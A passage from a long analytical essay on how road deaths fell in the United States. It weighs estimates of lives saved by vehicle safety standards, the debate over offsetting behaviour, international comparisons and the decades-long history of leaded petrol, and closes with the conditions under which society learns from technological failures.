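Removing the devices in a different order would change how the 619 are divided among them but not the total. Kahane admits that it is "a leap of faith" to assume that these survivors exist, since nobody can identify them. He also assumes that without the equipment people would have driven just as far and in the same way. If deaths had kept climbing, he writes, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have stayed home on the most dangerous nights.

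### What the estimates show

This table gives Kahane's results for people in cars and light trucks in selected years.

| Year | Actual deaths | Estimated deaths with 1960 technology and no belts | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 28,183 | 28,298 | 0.4% |
| 1966 | 39,130 | 39,465 | 0.8% |
| 1984 | 30,177 | 34,935 | 13.6% |
| 1988 | 34,245 | 45,461 | 24.7% |
| 2007 | 29,009 | 59,246 | 51.0% |
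| 2012 | 21,696 | 49,214 | 55.9% |

Safety equipment saved fewer than 1,000 lives a year before 1968. The number reached about 4,000 in 1978, then barely changed for six years because fewer people were wearing belts. It rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988, as states passed belt laws, and peaked at 30,312 in 2007. From 1960 to 2012, safety equipment saved 613,501 lives, more than half of them through seat belts.

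The jump in the 1980s is calculated from the formula, not observed. Actual deaths in cars and light trucks rose by 13 percent between 1984 and 1988. Kahane's figures imply that they would have risen by 30 percent if nobody had worn a belt and cars had still had 1960 technology. This is possible, since the country was recovering from a recession and people were driving more, but it is a big rise for four years.

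Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, extend the count to 2019 and compare it with the cost. (FMVSS stands for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards.) They estimate that the equipment saved 40,099 people in 2019 alone. The average new car that year had 239 pounds of safety equipment, worth $2,428, beyond what every 1965 car had. From 1968 to 2019 the equipment cost just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the fuel needed to carry it, or about $1.2 million for each life saved.

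The estimated benefits are $17.3 trillion. Most of that is the value placed on avoiding early death and disability. Avoided economic losses, including medical bills, lost work and damaged cars, make up $3.7 trillion.

### Equipment that no rule required

These totals include a lot that carmakers did voluntarily, though people often quote them as the achievement of federal regulation. Kahane counts the door locks that carmakers strengthened in the 1950s and 1960s, and the softer dashboards of the late 1960s and 1970s, which went beyond what the standard for interiors required. He also counts seat belt pretensioners, which tighten the belt at the start of a crash, and load limiters, which let it out slightly before it can break someone's ribs. No rule required either of them.

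Simons and colleagues try to separate the effect of regulation from that of voluntary adoption by looking at what share of new cars already met each standard just before the government formally proposed it. If 30 percent did, and every car met the standard two years later, they treat 30 percent of cars as voluntary from then on and credit the other 70 percent to the standard. By this method, federal standards saved 552,174 people, or 64 percent of the total. The share was 18 percent in 1968, passed half in 1986 and settled at about 69 percent in the 2000s.

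This could be wrong in either direction. Some of the early voluntary equipment may have been too weak to meet the later standard, in which case the standard deserves more credit. But the method also assumes that no more makers would have adopted the device without a rule, which is often hard to believe. The share of new light trucks with electronic stability control rose from 17 percent in 2004 to 49 percent in 2007, five years before it became compulsory. Makers would probably have kept adding it, at least to their more expensive models.

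The method also credits the federal standard with saving a life when someone survives because of a seat belt the standard required, even if she wore it only to avoid a state fine.

### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published a study finding that the federal standards hadn't reduced road deaths. He thought that drivers trade safety against time. Someone who drives faster arrives sooner and has more time to earn money, but is more likely to die on the way. Belts and padded dashboards make speeding less dangerous for drivers, so they speed more. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, and some of its victims are pedestrians and cyclists, whom these features don't protect.

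Peltzman used the trend from before the standards to predict how many people would have died without them, then compared the prediction with the actual number of deaths. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit". After they allowed for other factors, the 1966 law seemed to have caused more crashes, but milder ones.

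Other papers soon re-examined Peltzman's argument. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and argued that evidence Peltzman had left out showed the standards were saving lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the engineering effects of the devices "appear to swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, put better data into Peltzman's model and found that the standards had been important and that there was little or no offsetting.

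Garbacz's result is the most damaging because it suggests that Peltzman's finding came more from his data than from his theory. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect. That seems fair, since Crandall and Graham found some offsetting.

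The effect probably also depends on the device. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working and may follow the car ahead more closely because of them. Few drivers know whether their steering column will collapse in a crash, so a collapsible column is unlikely to make them reckless. Kahane estimates that these columns saved about 80,000 people up to 2012, more than any device except the seat belt.

Safer cars don't seem to explain the recent rise in American pedestrian deaths either. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that the American pedestrian death rate rose by 50 percent between 2013 and 2022. In 27 other rich countries, where cars have much the same safety equipment, the rate typically fell by about a quarter.

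### The long decline before 1966

Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, raised a simpler objection in *Evans Responds* (2004). He noted that deaths per mile fell by 72 percent in the 35 years after 1966, but by 75 percent in the 35 years from 1921 to 1956. He asked how lawsuits and vehicle regulation could be important when a slightly larger fall had come before either.

His figures work out at 3.9 percent a year in the early period and 3.6 percent in the later one. But they skip the decade between 1956 and 1966, and for the last five years of it the rate was rising. The federal roads agency's series, which runs through the whole century, gives a more complete comparison. The yearly fall between two dates is

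1 − (last rate / first rate)^(1 / number of years)

The death rate fell from 21.02 per 100 million miles in 1923 to 5.50 in 1966 and 1.10 in 2011. That is 3.1 percent a year before the 1966 safety law and 3.5 percent a year after it. If the second period runs to 2024, when the rate was 1.19, the fall is only 2.6 percent a year. The rate fell a little faster or a little slower after 1966 than before, depending on the end year, so these figures alone show no clear change in 1966.

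A steady trend may not have a steady cause, though. Evans attributes the typical long decline in countries with many cars to causes such as better traffic law and a population that gets used to traffic. Such gains may run out, and the rise in the American rate from 1961 to 1966 may be a sign that they were running out. Kahane points to another cause of the rise, baby boomers starting to drive. They turned 25 in the 1970s, and people that age have far fewer fatal crashes than teenagers, so the rate would have fallen somewhat even without a safety law.

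NHTSA's estimates imply that much of the fall did not come from changes to vehicles. In 2011, 32,479 people died on American roads. Simons and colleagues estimate that safety equipment saved another 26,156 people that year, 18,024 of them because of federal standards. Adding the people saved to the toll gives the death rates in the following table.

| | Deaths per 100 million miles, 2011 | Fall since 1966 |
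|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 1.10 | 80% |
| Without the lives credited to federal standards | 1.71 | 69% |
| Without any of the safety equipment | 1.99 | 64% |

If the government's figures are right, federal standards cut deaths in 2011 by a little more than a third, from about 50,500 to 32,500. Even without the standards, the death rate would have fallen by more than two-thirds between 1966 and 2011, or about 2.6 percent a year instead of 3.5. That fall would have come from safety equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily and from changes in roads, medical care, drinking and the age of drivers.

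This partly reconciles Evans with NHTSA. An extra percentage point of decline each year saves a huge number of people over several decades, but it is hard to see in a death rate that was already falling by 3 percent a year and that fluctuates.

### What crash records leave out

Vikram Maheshri of the University of Houston and Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution think NHTSA's figures for individual devices are unreliable in the first place. The argument of Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, starts from the fact that a driver's chance of dying is the product of two others:

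chance of dying = chance of crashing × chance of dying in a crash

Police reports and NHTSA's database of fatal crashes can show how a belt changes the chance of dying in a crash, but not whether it changes the chance of crashing, because they leave out trips without a crash. Careful people are more likely to wear belts, and wearing one may make people less careful, but researchers can't separate the two effects using these records.

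Kahane estimates how many people seat belts saved by multiplying the number of belted people who died by a fixed factor. If belted drivers took more risks and more of them died, his estimate of lives saved would rise.

Maheshri and Winston compare estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths. Studies based on crash tests or crash records typically find that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent. (Maheshri and Winston list Kahane's figures under crash tests, but NHTSA took them from real crashes.) Other studies compare total deaths in states that had a belt law with those in states that didn't have one yet. Total deaths include the effects of any change in driving, and these studies find reductions of only 4 to 9 percent.

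Much of the large gap between the two groups of studies comes from comparing different things. The first group measures how much a belt protects someone who wears it, while the second mostly measures how a law changes deaths across a whole state, where many people already wore belts and many others ignored the law. Suppose belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent and a law raises belt use from 30 to 50 percent. For every 100 deaths in cars that would occur if nobody wore a belt, the number would fall from 86.5 to 77.5, or about 10 percent. The percentage fall in all road deaths would be smaller, because some of the dead are pedestrians and motorcyclists. It would be smaller still if the people who obeyed the law were mostly careful drivers who seldom crashed. A law that cuts deaths by 5 to 9 percent is therefore quite consistent with a belt that cuts the wearer's risk by 45 percent.

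Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different things, but they don't think this can explain the gap. They have one good piece of evidence, a 2003 study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav that used seat belt laws to estimate the effect of wearing a belt. Its result was no larger than the others. The official figure may well be too high for people who buckle up because of a law.

But offsetting behaviour would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If a belt cuts the chance of dying in a given crash by 45 percent, but belted people end up only 10 percent less likely to die, they must have 64 percent more crashes of the same severity than they would without belts. A change that large should be easy to see in insurance claims.

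As a rough check, Maheshri and Winston also report that belt use rose from about 70 percent in 2000 to 92 percent in 2023, while road deaths fell by only 2 percent. But Americans drove more in 2023 than in 2000, and the deaths include those of pedestrians, whose death rate rose sharply after 2013. Maheshri and Winston concede that the comparison doesn't hold other influences constant.

Maheshri and Winston also conclude that governments made safety devices compulsory too early. They note that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed belt laws in 1984. A third of drivers still weren't wearing belts in 1995, when nearly every state had a law, and they take this as a sign that many people found belts more trouble than they were worth. NHTSA's cost estimates leave out this inconvenience. But Maheshri and Winston also say there is little evidence that many people mind wearing a belt today. This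 suggests that drivers in 1985 overestimated the trouble, since much of it went away once belts became a habit.

They say the same about air bags, which makers were already fitting when the law began to require them in 1998. But this was hardly the result of a free market, because federal rules had required makers to fit air bags or automatic belts since the 1987 models.

The argument is more convincing for newer technology. In 2024 NHTSA ordered makers to put automatic emergency braking in all new cars and light trucks by 2029, relying partly on crash records and track tests. Maheshri and Winston, with Yidi Wu, studied braking and other driver-assistance systems by comparing otherwise identical cars, including ones that never crashed. They could do this because makers often added the systems to one version of a model before another. They found 11 to 14 percent fewer crashes overall and about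 a third fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes among cars with the systems. An earlier simulation had suggested that automatic braking could cut a pedestrian's risk of death by as much as 85 percent. These figures are for different kinds of crashes, but regulators should prefer studies that include cars that didn't crash.

Even if NHTSA's estimate of the standards' benefits were five times too high, the true benefits would still be about $3.5 trillion, three times the cost. But that margin depends on how much value people put on staying alive and healthy. The economic losses avoided, such as medical bills and lost work, come to only 3.5 times the cost, so if they were also five times too high, they would be less than the cost.

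### Why other countries did better

*Traffic Fatality Reductions* (Evans, 2014) compares deaths per vehicle in the United States and 25 other countries. The United States had the lowest rate in the early 1970s, but by 2011 it had only the 19th lowest.

Most countries don't have good estimates of how far people drive, so Evans divided each country's road deaths in a given year by the highest number it had ever recorded. The United States and the Netherlands both peaked in 1972. By 2011 American deaths had fallen from 54,589 to 32,367, or 41 percent, and Dutch deaths from 3,506 to 661, or 81 percent. If American deaths had also fallen by 81 percent, there would have been about 22,000 fewer in 2011. In all 25 other countries, deaths had fallen from their peak by a larger percentage than in the United States.

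The measure ignores growth in driving, which was faster in the United States than in Britain, for example. But the gap remains in deaths per kilometre, which fell between 1970 and 2011 by 77 percent in the United States and 89 percent in Britain. If the American rate had fallen as fast as Britain's, 15,661 people would have died on American roads in 2011, less than half the actual number.

Geography also affects death rates. NHTSA found that in 2013 a mile on a rural local road in the United States was 6.6 times as deadly as a mile on an urban interstate, so a crowded country with many motorways will have a lower rate than an emptier one. This could explain why one country is more dangerous than another, but it could explain much less of why the United States fell from first to 19th, because it already had its rural roads in 1970. Countries that started with higher rates also had more room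 to improve, which would explain why they caught up with the United States but not why they overtook it.

The gap between the United States and other rich countries kept growing after 2000. *Vital Signs* (Sauber-Schatz, Ederer and colleagues) found that road deaths per person fell by 31 percent in the United States from 2000 to 2013 and by an average of 56 percent in 19 other rich countries. From 2013 to 2022, according to the CDC, the American rate rose by 22.5 percent, while the typical rate elsewhere fell by about a fifth. The Transportation Research Board had already set up a committee to study what the leading countries in road safety were doing, particularly about how people drive.

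Evans blames American policy for stressing the wrong thing. In a letter written during the scandals over defects in Toyota and GM cars, Evans ranked vehicles below roads as an influence on safety, and roads far below the behaviour of drivers. People alleged that the defects had played some part in fewer than 100 deaths in a decade, he wrote, while more than 450,000 Americans died on the roads. (GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths from the ignition switch alone, which hardly changes the proportions.)

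His numbers don't quite prove this. They show that other countries did better, but he doesn't measure how much each one did about speeding, drinking or belts, or how much it spent. The United States didn't ignore drivers either. One of the 1966 laws covered state programmes for drivers and roads, and state belt laws were the most successful part of American policy by NHTSA's count.

The gap probably comes from roads, driving habits and enforcement rather than from the cars, since the same companies sell similar models throughout the rich world. If Evans is right about drivers, the United States needed more regulation of a different kind, and his comparison doesn't support the idea that engineers would have solved the problem if left alone.

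### Inventing it, installing it, using it

Carmakers, their suppliers and outside researchers developed nearly all the important safety devices before any rule required them. Regulation mattered more in getting the devices into every car, and most of all in getting people to use them. The table shows this for five devices, with Kahane's estimates of the lives they saved.

| Device | Who developed it | How it got into every new car | What made people use it | Lives saved, 1960–2012 |
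|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Aviation researchers and Volvo | Federal standard, 1968 | State laws, from 1984 | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | GM | Makers, then a federal standard in 1968 | Works by itself | 79,989 |
| Frontal air bags | Makers and suppliers | Federal order of 1984 and law of 1991 | Works by itself, but children must sit in the back | 42,856 |
| Stronger door locks | Makers, after Cornell's research | Makers, from the 1956 models, then a federal standard | Works when the door is shut | 42,135 |
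| Electronic stability control | Makers and suppliers | Makers, then a federal standard for 2012 | Works by itself | 6,169 |

Carmakers did best with devices that were cheap and required no action from the driver, such as the door locks and the steering columns, though most already knew a rule was coming when they adopted the columns. For these devices, the law mainly made the slower companies adopt them and kept any company from dropping them later.

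Seat belts saved more people than all the other safety devices together. Ford couldn't sell them to most buyers in 1956, and although the federal standard of 1968 put them in every new car, most drivers still didn't wear them. State fines got most drivers to wear belts, and carmakers lobbied for those fines only to avoid having to install air bags.

NHTSA's figure of a little more than a third fewer deaths in 2011 is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the standards achieved, as long as the states share the credit. It is probably somewhat too high, because makers would have kept adding some of the equipment anyway and protected drivers may take a few more risks. It also leaves out the effects of state laws and federal money meant to reduce drunk driving and speeding and to improve roads, so it doesn't measure everything the government did.

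The claim that ordinary engineering made cars safe is true in the sense that engineers designed all the remedies. The stronger claim, that carmakers would have made the same improvements without regulation, holds fairly well for door locks and steering columns. But in the same 2011 figures, the equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily saved about 8,100 people, fewer than half as many as the equipment credited to federal standards.

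## Which harms of the car were noticed late or could not be undone?

Seat belts, air bags and stronger door locks deal with crashes. Cars have also harmed people who were never in a car, and engineers and regulators were far slower to correct those harms. The best-documented case is leaded petrol, which put a known poison into the air of nearly every country. Experts warned about it in 1922, before it went on sale, and the last country to sell it stopped in 2021.

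### A penny's worth of lead

An engine gets more work out of petrol if it compresses the fuel and air more before burning them. But with the petrol of the 1910s, high compression caused "knock", a sudden burning that rattled the engine and could damage it. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, said in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) that cars were using only about 5 percent of the energy in their fuel. GM could build a more efficient engine, but drivers wouldn't accept one that knocked.

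According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, Kettering's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found on 9 December 1921 that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped engine knock. Two to four grams were enough for a gallon of petrol and cost about a penny.

GM already knew that alcohol could also prevent knock. Thomas Midgley, who led the search, had driven a car to an engineers' meeting that October on petrol mixed with 30 percent alcohol. He praised alcohol for burning cleanly and without knock, but estimated that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. He later calculated that lead could earn the company $36 million a year. By April 1925 he was telling chemists that no other known material would prevent knock.

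Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe the warnings GM received. In 1922 a chemist told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked GM whether it had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that it had, very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey later formed the Ethyl Corporation to market it under a name that left out "lead".

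### The inquiry of 1925

Concentrated tetraethyl lead was killing the workers who made it. Kovarik counts seven deaths at GM's and DuPont's plants between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, which nobody outside the companies connected. Then, in late October 1924, five men at Standard Oil's new plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died within a week, some of them in straitjackets. Workers called the DuPont plant the "house of butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. (Kovarik elsewhere gives a total of at least 19 deaths at the three plants, while Needleman and Gee count at least 11.)

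New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. Almost immediately, the US Bureau of Mines reported that animal experiments showed little danger to the public. GM had paid for the experiments, and Ethyl had the right to approve the reports. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, objected that the researchers had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and hadn't let lead dust build up.

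Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and Cumming held a conference in Washington on 20 May. He told the participants that no federal law allowed his service to stop the sale of the additive, even if they found it harmful.

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom GM had hired to investigate the poisonings, made the argument that prevailed. He promised that sales would stop at once if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, but said that nobody should discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinion". But the medical director of a New York hospital argued that the fuel was under suspicion and should stay off the market until somebody proved it safe.

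Kehoe's position had some merit, because the critics had little evidence about lead's effects on the public and nobody can prove that a substance is perfectly safe. But *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) explains how it favoured the companies. They could keep selling lead for decades even if it was harmful, because proof would take that long. The rule would have been fair only if independent researchers had been looking for that proof.

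A committee appointed by Surgeon General Hugh Cumming spent about seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded petrol, but it warned that longer use might cause chronic disease that would be harder to recognise, and said research must continue. Sales resumed in June, and the Public Health Service left that research to the industry on the advice of Robert Kehoe, an industry scientist.

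### Why everyone's lead looked normal

For the next four decades, Kehoe ran a laboratory in Cincinnati that GM, DuPont and Ethyl had set up. He began by comparing workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and couldn't do much harm. Critics pointed out that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe then went to a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead in the people, their food and their utensils, and took this as confirmation.

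Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the error through his work on the age of the Earth. He calculated that age, 4.5 billion years, from traces of lead in minerals, and had to keep out stray lead, which seemed to be everywhere. He also measured lead in Greenland ice, where each layer preserves the air of its time, and in ancient mummies.

In a 1965 article, Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused typical lead levels with natural ones. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. City air contained about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, roughly 2,000 times the pre-industrial level of 0.0005. The journal's editor had asked Kehoe to review the article, and Kehoe recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

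Robert Kehoe and Clair Patterson testified about lead before a Senate subcommittee on pollution in June 1966, the same month the Senate passed its car safety bill. Kehoe said there was no evidence of danger to the public. Patterson said that harm rises continuously with exposure, and that the poisonings doctors recognised were only the most severe cases.

### How the lead came out

In 1970 GM announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to meet a new air pollution law. Lead ruins the platinum inside the converters, so new cars would need unleaded petrol. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer had a reason to defend the lead additive.

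The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a rule based on health, in case carmakers found a substitute for platinum. It set aside a 1972 report from the National Academy of Sciences because many contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. In 1973 it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, saying that the Clean Air Act called for regulators to act before harm occurs, which was the reverse of Kehoe's principle.

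Strong evidence about children came only after that. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a doctor who later co-wrote the history with Gee, reported on lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. Teeth store lead for years, so they show past exposure that blood tests miss. Children with more lead in their teeth scored about five IQ points lower on average. The industry called the difference small and attacked Needleman personally.

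A five-point drop in IQ is a small change for one child but a large one for a population. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of people score below 70. If everyone's score drops by five points, that share rises to 4.8 percent, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1.0 percent.

The phase-out then provided good evidence that lead from petrol was getting into people's blood. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in US petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Leaded petrol had largely left the American market by 1986, and the government banned it in 1996. In 2002, 117 countries were still using it. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

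### Counting the damage

The best-known estimate for the United States comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They used blood samples that government surveys had taken from 11,616 young children since 1976. For children born between 1940 and 1975, they predicted blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol the country was burning. They then applied an estimate of the IQ loss at each level of blood lead.

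"Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood" (2022) concluded that more than half of Americans alive in 2015 had had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood in early childhood. The current US threshold for intervention is 3.5 micrograms. The paper estimated that lead exposure had reduced the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The average loss for people born between 1966 and 1970 was 5.9 points.

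Much of that total depends on predicted blood lead levels. McFarland and colleagues attribute about 42 percent of the lost IQ points to people born between 1961 and 1975, but nobody measured blood lead in a national sample of those children as infants. The predictions are plausible for the later birth years, since the first national survey, from 1976 to 1980, found more than 5 micrograms per decilitre in nearly every young child. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes, although they consider petrol the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s.

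Lead's effect on IQ is hard to isolate because poor children tend to have more lead in their blood and also other disadvantages that lower test scores. The IQ figures come from Bruce Lanphear and colleagues' *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (2005), which pooled seven studies and found no safe threshold. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that it used the blood measurement most strongly associated with IQ, and that this association might partly reflect family circumstances the analysis hadn't controlled for. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the researchers, originally including Ernhart, had agreed in advance to choose the measurement that way. This means they didn't choose the method to suit the results, but using the strongest association can still exaggerate an effect.

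Better evidence comes from cases where a regulation or an accident changed people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their income. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) reports that in five such studies of lead and cognitive ability, this method gave larger effects than ordinary statistical adjustment did. Lead therefore very probably lowers intelligence, and the pooled estimate may be too low. The size of the loss at low exposures is much less certain. Changing one assumption in the paper's estimate of the lifetime earnings lost to today's childhood exposure lowered the figure for North America from 5.2 to 0.7 percent.

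Estimates of deaths vary even more. UNEP cites an estimate that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year, about as many as occur on the world's roads. *Chronic lead exposure and burden of cardiovascular disease during 1990–2019* attributes 0.85 million deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2019 to lead from all sources, with a range of 0.52 to 1.21 million. Both figures come from models, because no death certificate can show that lead caused a particular heart attack. Chen and colleagues cite more direct evidence from research which found that stock-car races raised deaths among elderly people while the cars still used leaded fuel, as they did until 2007.

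The harm from leaded petrol has outlasted its use in cars. Aaron Reuben, one of McFarland's co-authors, told Duke University that an injury from a car accident may heal, but lead exposure appears to have lifelong effects. Lead also stays in the soil, and wind and traffic stir it up again. Chen and colleagues report that 30 to 40 percent of the lead in London's air today comes from leaded petrol burned in the past.

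### Why crashes taught nothing about lead

The companies corrected the failure that looked like an accident. After men died at the plants, Ethyl adopted the safety measures that the 1926 committee recommended for handling the concentrated additive. Kehoe had separated the danger to workers from the danger to the public, which nobody addressed.

Harm from the lead in petrol was harder to detect than harm from crashes. In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that it would develop gradually and unnoticed until almost everyone was using the fuel, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* reports that Henderson said later that year that 999 doctors in 1,000 would fail to recognise poisoning from inhaled lead, and that laboratories couldn't widely measure small amounts of lead until about 1970.

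Researchers also had nobody to compare the victims with, because every American was breathing lead. Cornell's investigators, by contrast, could compare people thrown from a car with people who stayed inside.

At the 1925 conference on leaded gasoline, Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings. That reasoning would have been sensible for a faulty brake, which causes visible accidents, but Haven Emerson of Columbia University warned that counting deaths would miss the mental damage to people who survived. Road safety agencies count deaths, and deaths per mile fell for most of the years in which Americans burned more and more lead, so cars were getting safer by the usual measure.

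### Carbon dioxide and taller vehicles

Carbon dioxide is a normal product of burning petrol, so engineers can't remove it by improving the combustion. A litre of petrol contains about 0.64 kilograms of carbon and produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, since each 12 grams of carbon forms 44 grams of the gas. Catalytic converters don't help, since they turn carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide. UNEP attributes nearly a quarter of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions to transport, which includes lorries, ships and aircraft as well as cars.

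Some of the carbon dioxide from cars stays in the air for thousands of years. If all carbon dioxide emissions stopped, the global temperature would roughly stop rising, but it wouldn't fall back for centuries. Electric cars can reduce future emissions, especially with clean power, but a recall can't remove what earlier cars released.

American pedestrian deaths are easy to see and count, but the people killed didn't choose the vehicles that hit them. A low bonnet usually hits an adult's legs first, while a tall, blunt front can hit the chest, or a child's head. A tall front also hides more of the road just ahead. Canis notes that safety policy has concentrated on people inside vehicles. People outside vehicles, including motorcyclists, rose from 20 percent of road deaths in 2000 to 34 percent in 2018, partly because fewer occupants were dying.

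It is unclear how much of the rise in pedestrian deaths comes from vehicle size. The researchers Stobbe cites say the trend toward taller, larger vehicles works against safety, and officials also blame phones. Phones can't be the whole explanation, because drivers in other rich countries have them too and pedestrians there have become safer. Drivers killed 7 percent fewer American pedestrians in 2025 than in 2024, but still more than before the pandemic.

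In new vehicles, carmakers and regulators could correct the harm that the front of a car does to pedestrians, just as they strengthened door locks. By 2020 other countries required systems that reduce this harm. But star ratings would do less to encourage such changes, because buyers gain nothing personally from a front that injures pedestrians less.

### How far these harms count against the comparison

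| Harm | Visibility | Delay | Attribution | Reversibility | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Obvious | None | Investigators can examine the wreck | Deaths are final, but makers can repair the cars | Mostly people in cars, also pedestrians |
| Leaded petrol | Hidden, except in the factories | Years to decades | Only by comparing large groups | Emissions stopped, but brain damage and lead in soil remain | Everyone, especially children |
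| Carbon dioxide | Hidden without measurement | Decades | To total emissions, not to one car | New emissions can stop, but most of the warming remains | Everyone, including people not yet born |
| Taller vehicles | Deaths obvious, their cause less so | Years for the trend to show | Clear for the crash, uncertain for the vehicle's height | Makers can redesign new vehicles | Pedestrians |

Taller vehicles are the weakest evidence against the claim that society could survive and correct the car's failures. Each crash harms a limited number of people, and ordinary engineering can fix the problem, but someone other than the buyer has to demand the fix. Carbon dioxide is a more serious exception because the harm is still growing and most of it can't be reversed. It doesn't show that society can't survive the car, but it is too early to count it among the failures that society has survived.

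Society survived leaded petrol, and governments eventually removed it everywhere, so correction after the fact did succeed. But the correction began about fifty years after experts had described the danger, and much of its early momentum came from the need to protect catalytic converters, which lead ruins. It also came too late for people whose brains had already absorbed lead.

The damage from leaded petrol was survivable, but not because of good judgement. People would probably have noticed a much stronger poison sooner, as they noticed the effects of tetraethyl lead in the factories. But the committee allowed sales to resume in 1926 while acknowledging that it didn't know what decades of exposure would do.

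## Why could makers and regulators learn from crashes?

Cornell's researchers needed only a few years of crash reports to discover that car doors were bursting open and that people were dying as a result. Carmakers had stronger locks on sale within two years. Strong evidence that leaded petrol harmed children took half a century, though far more people breathed lead than ever fell out of a car. Money explains part of the difference, since the lead companies paid for most of the research on their own product. But it is also much easier to learn from crashes than from slow poisoning, and the door locks show why. The improvement depended on six conditions:

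1. Each failure did limited harm. A crash killed one or two people and left the police, the university and the car industry able to work on the problem.
2. The failures were many and nearly independent. Thousands of separate crashes let researchers compare people who had flown out with people who had stayed inside.
3. People could see the failure and trace its cause. A police officer could look at a wreck and write down that the door was open.
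4. People could repair or replace the product. Makers put better locks on the next models, and owners eventually scrapped the old cars.
5. The hazard changed more slowly than the response. Doors were still bursting open in the same way when the new locks arrived.
6. Someone acted on the finding. Makers improved the locks voluntarily, but they put seat belts in every car only when a law obliged them to.

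Morone and Woodhouse (1988) give a shorter list in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides. They argue that trial and error works well when mistakes are "bearably mild" and people get clear information about them fairly soon. These two requirements cover most of the list above but leave out the duty to act. By 1955 the evidence for seat belts was fairly clear and no single crash threatened the country, yet most new cars lacked belts for another decade.

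### Small and separate failures

The total number of road deaths comes from a great many crashes, and no single crash changes it much. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) calls such harms thin-tailed. Body weight is thin-tailed, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth is fat-tailed, since one billionaire can own more than millions of other people combined. The paper adds that when a pedestrian crosses the street at the wrong moment and dies, this doesn't cause others to make the same mistake and, if anything, makes them more careful.

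When deaths are nearly independent, chance alone moves the yearly total by roughly its square root. In 2024, 39,254 Americans died on the roads, so chance would move the total by about 200 deaths, or half a percent. Chance therefore could not explain the 7 percent rise in road deaths in 2020.

Some technologies fail very differently from cars. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents*, he describes systems in which two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer foresaw and get past the safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, with "no slack or buffer or give" between its parts (quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*), the trouble spreads before the operators understand it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought that highly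 complex systems couldn't avoid them.

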